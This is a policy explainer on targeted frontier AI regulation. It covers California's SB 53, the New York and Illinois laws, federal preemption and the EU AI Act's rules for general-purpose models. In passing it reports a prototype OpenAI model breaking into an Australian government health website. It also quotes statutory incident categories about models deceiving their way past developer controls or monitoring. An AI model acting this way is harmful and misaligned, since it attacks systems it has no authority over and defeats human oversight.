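# Could other countries adopt a targeted, frontier-focused model of AI regulation?

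## What is a targeted frontier AI law, and what would adopting one mean?

A targeted frontier AI law is a statute that imposes duties only on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It leaves everyday uses of AI, such as the chatbot on a bank's website or the software that sorts job applications, to other rules. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate one. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement included neither a draft bill nor a threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover.

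The European Union regulates the same models under a comprehensive AI law. A comprehensive law is a single law that covers AI across many uses and sectors, and it usually imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. Many other countries have no binding rules for these models.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A statute needs a test that is easier to measure than capability, so SB 53 defines a frontier model as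 a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computational operations.

Few companies build such models because few can pay for them. A statement in support of SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, put the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars per company. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, put the cost of the computing clusters then under construction at about $10 billion each. By the group's count, in a typical year since 2010, only about three notable models used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest one.

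Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article states that no existing model had passed 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 times that amount. If the threshold stays at 10^26, the number of models above it will probably not stay small. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

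The companies are also concentrated in a few countries. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Counted by developer, American companies had built 26 of them, Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two and Saudi Aramco one. The list is dated, but the United States and China are still the main host countries, meaning countries where frontier developers are based. In nearly every other country, a frontier law would mostly regulate foreign companies.

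### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The same letters often stand for operations per second, but the laws refer to the total.

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's law, gives an approximation for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

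C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the product is 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a smaller model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

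A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The American state laws set it at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU presumes a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Of the two models, the larger exceeds both thresholds, while the smaller exceeds the European threshold but reaches less than a fifth of the American one.

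Many recent models are sparse, also called mixture-of-experts models. They divide much of their network into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared the resulting estimate with a fuller count of operations and found the ratio between the two close to one at every level of sparsity. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, also uses active parameters and adds a correction for the work of routing tokens to experts. The Commission offers no separate formula for sparse models, but its general rule of counting the operations performed also implies using active parameters.

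Estimates of a model's training compute can differ by a factor of thirty depending on whether they count all of its parameters or only the active ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters in the formula | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
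|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dense example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller dense example | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, active parameters (correct) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, narrowly | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all parameters (incorrect) | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The DeepSeek figures cover only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission counts those too, along with the computation a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discards, but it excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any parent model from which a developer distils a new one. An extra 3% would put V4-Pro over the European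 threshold. It is hard to tell whether the later phases add that much, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold has some room for judgement.

A developer can instead calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example figures for an H100, a common Nvidia chip, are a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and half of that achieved. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for a little over three weeks, which helps explain why the list of developers is short.

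### Regulating the developer or the use

There are at least two reasons to write a law around the training of a model, even though most harm happens later, when somebody uses it. First, a single foundation model can underlie thousands of applications, so a dangerous ability in the model is present in all of them, and its developer is best placed to test for that ability before release. Second, some risks arise before release. Thieves can steal the model's weights (its parameters), and the model can cause damage while the developer is still using it internally.

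Other lawmakers regulate particular uses of AI, because the harm depends on the setting. Bommasani and colleagues mention a Colorado law that put a duty of care on the developers and deployers of AI systems that make decisions about people, and a Utah law requiring chatbots in certain applications to identify themselves as artificial. Neither problem depends on training compute. A simple scoring program can discriminate against job applicants just as a frontier model can.

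A legislature can combine targeted and comprehensive regulation, so the two are better understood as ends of a range than as separate categories. The EU's AI Act is comprehensive but still has a frontier tier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute of 10^23 operations is one sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as notifying the Commission and keeping the model safe and secure. The Commission can also designate a model for this tier regardless of its training compute.

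A law that covers very few developers can be mild or strict. SB 53 is near the mild end and mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage severe risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury. Illinois goes further and requires an independent audit of whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier frameworks, notes that California and New York considered a mandatory outside check but dropped it.

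The strictest laws of this kind would let a government block a model's release. In 2026 the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, CSIS reports, but the order it issued that June set up only a voluntary scheme. Australia's plan, which includes independent evaluation of models and a new regulator, would fall somewhere between requiring disclosure and letting the government block a release, but exactly where depends on a bill that has not yet been published.

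The case for a narrow law is that it spares smaller companies the cost of compliance while addressing the gravest risks. California's legislators wrote that they wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The few companies the law covers can afford the paperwork. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds that disclosure gives the state information about risks while leaving companies free to experiment.

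The case against such a law is that it doesn't cover most of the harm AI does to people today. Discrimination by a hiring tool falls far short of the 50-casualty threshold, and so does a faked intimate image, however bad it is for the victim. Bommasani and colleagues themselves exclude AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse from their study of frontier models. Supporters can reply that other statutes deal with those problems, but that reply is weaker in a country where the frontier law would be the only AI law.

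### Four meanings of adoption

A claim that other countries are "adopting" the targeted model can mean four things, and it may be true in only one sense.

In the most demanding sense, adoption means that another legislature passes its own law with duties only for frontier developers. That law need not copy the original exactly, and it may be stricter. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the proposals of an Australian parliamentary committee, which wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the laboratories. This is far more than SB 53 requires, though the committee's report does not itself change the law.

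A government can also borrow single elements, such as the threshold, the safety framework or the incident report, and put them into a different kind of law. The American threshold, for example, comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but the states kept the threshold. Similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing, though. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Several of the nine predate SB 53, and leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before California required them.

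In a third sense of adoption, companies apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere without any foreign government acting. Brookings expects this to happen within the United States because it thinks companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Some duties would carry across national borders better than others. Anyone in the world can read a safety framework on a company's website, but an incident report under SB 53 goes to a California agency. The statute provides for sharing the report with state bodies and the federal government, and doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia's experience shows what can happen without a reporting duty. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026, and OpenAI told the government only in September,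 in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day.

Voluntary commitments with the same content would be adoption in the weakest sense. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments to write safety frameworks and to assess and reduce severe risks, which is much of what SB 53 now requires by law; CSIS counts 20 signatories. A company that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation but faces no statutory penalty. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators gave as a reason for acting that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

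## What do the American frontier laws require, and will Congress replace them?

The three American frontier laws share most of their text, which originated in California. Congress could override all three by passing a federal law on the same matter, a power called preemption. A foreign legislator choosing a text to copy therefore needs to know what the state laws contain and how long they are likely to last.

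### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter than its current law. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the means to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation.

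Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections, according to the trade news site CIO Dive, was that it failed to address smaller developers. He then convened experts to draw up a policy framework for frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill. Their work became the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and the legislature cited its principles in the opening findings of SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he called the law a blueprint for other states.

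SB 53 did not fix the omission that CIO Dive mentions. It puts its heaviest duties on large developers, and its findings say only that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. The main change was in what the large companies must do. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability, put duties on computing providers or prohibit the release of a dangerous model. It creates no new liability for harm, though it leaves existing remedies in place. The legislators wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put this in a statement of intent rather than among the duties.

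SB 53 lost its mandatory audits later, while it was before the legislature. Another analysis titled *SB 53*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a version that required yearly outside audits from 2030. The committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version requires large developers to explain their approach to using outside evaluators and report how far those evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require developers to hire any.

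These omissions matter because SB 53 is a compromise made in the state where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. A government elsewhere may have less reason to protect those companies, and some of the discarded provisions might suit it better than the surviving ones. Many countries without a frontier developer host data centres, so a duty on computing providers would apply to businesses they can regulate. Liability would let injured residents sue in a local court. A shutdown duty is harder to borrow, since only somebody who controls a model can switch it off, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. SB 1047 never took effect, so a country borrowing from it would have no experience of how developers or courts treat its provisions.

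### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company can come under the law before it has a model to release. The $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

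The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A business that fine-tunes another company's published frontier model on a modest scale therefore seems to fall outside the definition. If so, a law with the same wording would cover almost none of the AI companies in a country where they mostly adapt foreign models.

**Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. They include:

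- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the measures it takes in response
- its review of those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its security for unreleased model weights
- the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

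The law makes the promises in a company's framework enforceable, but no official has to approve the framework and the statute sets no minimum standard for it. If a developer writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, it breaks the law by skipping the test, unless it amended the framework first. A developer that never made the promise can skip the test without breaking the law. Safety methods can therefore change without new legislation, but cautious lawyers also have a reason to keep the promises vague.

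Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

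Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

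**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
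2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. A thief could copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering the first category, as long as nobody is hurt. A prototype OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government health website, described earlier, is another example. If such an event injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, a developer would have to report it only if it fit the fourth category. A government that wants developers to report such intrusions would need a wider definition than California's.

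**Whistleblower protection.** A frontier developer may not prevent employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and may not punish them for doing so. Other employees must rely on California's general labour law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

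The court procedure favours the employee. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A successful employee can also recover legal fees. For this part of the law, the legislature widened the definition of a critical safety incident to include theft of model weights that damages only property.

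**Penalties.** The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest technology companies. Smaller frontier developers are legally required to report incidents but face no civil penalty under this provision for failing to do so.

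By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company could know before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) noted in its summary at the signing. If other countries settled on a different threshold, that could therefore influence California's.

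### What New York and Illinois changed

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois came next with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

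Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the three statutes as using the same core template. In the statutes themselves, the definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are the same in substance, and mostly word for word. New York's legislators also kept California's opening findings, including one that lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

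The enacted texts differ as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
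| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
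| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the running costs | Every year, with a share of the running costs |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York's shorter deadline came from bargaining. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and that the final agreement restored the legislature's 72 hours. When the deadline starts running may matter as much as its length. If it starts at discovery, a company investigating a confusing event could take weeks to conclude that it had discovered an incident, whereas in New York and Illinois a reasonable belief is enough.

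The powers of New York's new office may be a more lasting difference. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office issue regulations to implement the law and consider new reporting or publication requirements, while California's agencies can only recommend changes to the duties. This makes New York's law easier to keep current as the field quickly changes, but gives companies less certainty about what it will require.

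New York also requires each large frontier developer to file a statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This registration requirement gives the office no power to judge whether a model is safe, but it gives the state a list of companies and people to contact. An Australian government that learned of a break-in through a generic inbox might value also giving developers a named official to contact.

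Two other New York clauses would help a foreign drafter. The act applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which clearly covers a model built elsewhere but used there. SB 53 doesn't include a similar statement of its territorial reach. New York's office can also pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", and the act doesn't limit that phrase to American ones. Illinois and California list only state bodies and the federal government as recipients. It is uncertain whether New York's office would ever use its discretion to inform another country.

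California's frontier law already requires nearly the same internal whistleblower channel as the Illinois law, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Illinois goes slightly further than California by amending its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who reports a violation of the frontier law in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features, but the difference is greater with New York, whose frontier law has no whistleblower clause.

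### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Companies that become large frontier developers later have 90 days to comply.

The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To prevent leaks, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.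 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This kind of audit tests whether a company kept its promises. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the promises were good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The state also relies heavily on the auditor's judgement, because the act entitles officials only to a redacted version of the report. Even so, the audit would be a real change from California's system, where the attorney general has to learn of a broken promise from public documents, a whistleblower or an investigation.

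The Illinois requirement also depends on competent auditors being available. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that could help. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria must cover technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives this work to the existing agency, though some summaries still mention a new state commission.

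SB 813 explicitly doesn't oblige anyone to hire one of these organisations, but it gives companies a modest incentive to do so. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must meet independence standards, may not negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, and can lose their registration for misconduct.

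California has written rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but relies largely on general standards of competence to determine who can do them. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of controls needed to comply with "state law", which most naturally means California law. It is unclear whether an audit done only for Illinois would count. A foreign legislature that wants mandatory audits would probably need both an audit requirement and rules for auditors, and would have to decide whether to recognise American auditors or train its own.

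A country legislating in 2027 would also have to write its audit rules before anybody had published a report under the Illinois law. Illinois' first audits are due in 2028, and California's registry doesn't have to open until 2029.

### The federal proposals

Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also write a law that expressly displaces all state rules on a subject, including those that do not conflict with it. Whether a federal law displaces state rules is a separate choice from how strict it is, so Congress could pass a strict law that lets states add requirements, or a weak one that displaces all existing state rules on the subject.

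President Trump has so far gone further than Congress in opposing state AI laws, though he has less legal power to override them. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, since an executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute. New York's rewritten law and the Illinois law both came after the order, which suggests that the threat of litigation did not deter those two states.

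Three texts have since proposed a federal replacement or supplied wording for one. None of them had become law by December 2026.

- **The Obernolte-Trahan draft**, from June 2026, carries the names of Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Support from both parties gives it a better starting point than a purely partisan text. It has no legal force as a draft.
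- **The FRONTIER Act**, from July 2026, would preempt state laws for three years. A fixed term is a compromise between permanent preemption and none. It gives Congress time to see how a national rule works, and the states could regain their role if Congress did not renew it.
- **Anthropic's draft bill** is a proposal by one of the companies it would regulate. A company's draft has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it.

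The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, the auditor goes beyond what California requires. Because the accord isn't law, it can't preempt state laws, and the duties they impose still apply.

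The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. A new bill would need a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that a bill that only preempted state laws would have difficulty passing. A bill that offered something in exchange, such as national safety duties, might have a better chance, but its supporters would have to agree on both the duties and what happens to the state laws.

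A company that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and has a yearly audit would meet most of what all three states' frontier laws require. The remaining differences mostly concern paperwork and fees. This weakens the usual argument for a single federal law, which is that companies can't be expected to follow fifty different ones. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, which is a fair description of American AI law as a whole but fits the frontier laws less well. A better argument is that the federal government runs the intelligence agencies and deals with other countries, so it can do more than a state emergency office with a report about a stolen model or a weapons risk. Newsom himself, in a statement quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), said the technology demanded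 action "from every level of government".

The state legislatures have already planned for a federal law of this kind. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. New York has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois goes furthest and would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, if the federal law has equivalent incident reporting, protection against catastrophic risk and independent audits. If Congress legislated without preempting the states, developers could largely follow an equivalent federal law instead of the state laws, but a weaker one would leave the state duties in force.

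Congress could replace the state laws in 2027, but that looks less likely than not. The state laws have a head start, and every federal proposal has to begin again in the new Congress. A serious incident could change that quickly. It might build support for strict national rules, or for a fast federal law that requires less than the state laws do now.

### What a foreign government would be copying

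An Australian or Canadian statute modeled on an American state law would remain in force even if Congress preempted the state law. Preemption would change the setting in which the statute operated, and the extent of the change would depend on the federal law.

If Congress passed a stronger law, with mandatory audits or testing before release, a government that had copied California's SB 53 would have weaker rules. It might not need to strengthen its own law immediately, since American developers would have to meet the federal standard at home and some of the benefit would extend to the models they sell abroad. But it would have no direct right to the test results, which a federal agency might keep secret or share only with close allies. Copying the federal law in full would also be harder than copying SB 53. A small regulator can read a published framework, but it would need specialists,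 computing power and perhaps classified knowledge to test a frontier model for weapons risks.

A **similar law** would disrupt foreign plans least, because its duties would be familiar and a foreign regulator would have one American counterpart instead of three. The substitution clauses in the state laws would then also be worth borrowing. A foreign parliament could let a developer satisfy the local law by meeting an equivalent American one, if the developer also sent its incident reports to the local regulator. New York's requirement to send copies could serve as a model for that condition.

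A **weaker federal law that preempted state laws** would cause the most trouble. A foreign copy of SB 53 would be stricter than anything in force in the developers' home country. The government that adopted it could no longer argue that it was only asking companies to do what California already required, and it might face American pressure to relax its rules. Companies could also stop publishing frameworks that no American law required, and the foreign regulator would then have to obtain them on its own authority.

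Even a temporary preemption under the FRONTIER Act would suspend the audits due under the Illinois law in 2028 and 2029 if it began in 2027 and covered that law. Unless the federal law required its own audits, other governments would lose their first chance to see how compulsory audits of frontier developers work.

If Congress preempted SB 53, a foreign statute that accepts "compliance with SB 53" as sufficient would lose much of its content. A foreign legislature can avoid this by writing the framework, the reporting deadline and the definition of an incident into its own statute. Drafters could then also combine the best clauses from each state: Illinois' audit, New York's territorial scope and 72-hour deadline, and California's protection for whistleblowers. No American state has yet enacted that combination.

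## How does the European Union regulate the same models inside a comprehensive law?

Foreign drafters can start from the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead of an American text. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the chapter's heaviest duties start at a tenth of the American compute threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The study found that, of these, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

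### The parts of the AI Act

Most of the Act sorts AI by what people use it for, and it bans a few uses outright. These include manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways and scoring them unfairly, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A further ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

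High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, are legal but will have to meet detailed requirements, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI and deepfakes to carry a label.

The chapter on general-purpose models regulates the developer, however customers use the model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces this chapter for all 27 member states. National authorities enforce most of the rules on how AI is used, but the AI Office enforces them when one company supplies both the model and the product built on it.

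### Duties on general-purpose models

Some duties apply to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to regulators on request
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
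- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 has no equivalent of the duties on copyright and training content, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

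Models with systemic risk carry further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Designation can cover a small model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, which the American laws would miss. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

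A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, under the rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to do so before the run is finished.

The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* then adds four duties. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
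2. assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which security measures are adequate. Those details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states accept it as an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A developer that doesn't sign must still fulfil Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

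*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the Code measure by measure. A signatory first writes a safety framework, which it must settle at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling the framework. For each systemic risk, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its own framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold the model back, or restrict or withdraw it if it is already on the market. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

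SB 53 has no such rule against release, but the Code's rule is only as strict as the criteria the company writes. The AI Office can spot lenient criteria more easily than California's officials can, because it automatically receives the full framework rather than a published version that may be redacted.

During drafting, companies objected that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act, CSIS reports, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough, or the developer can't find suitable experts. As long as qualified evaluators remain scarce, the second exception could excuse many companies. After release, signatories must also give several independent evaluators free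 access to the model, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

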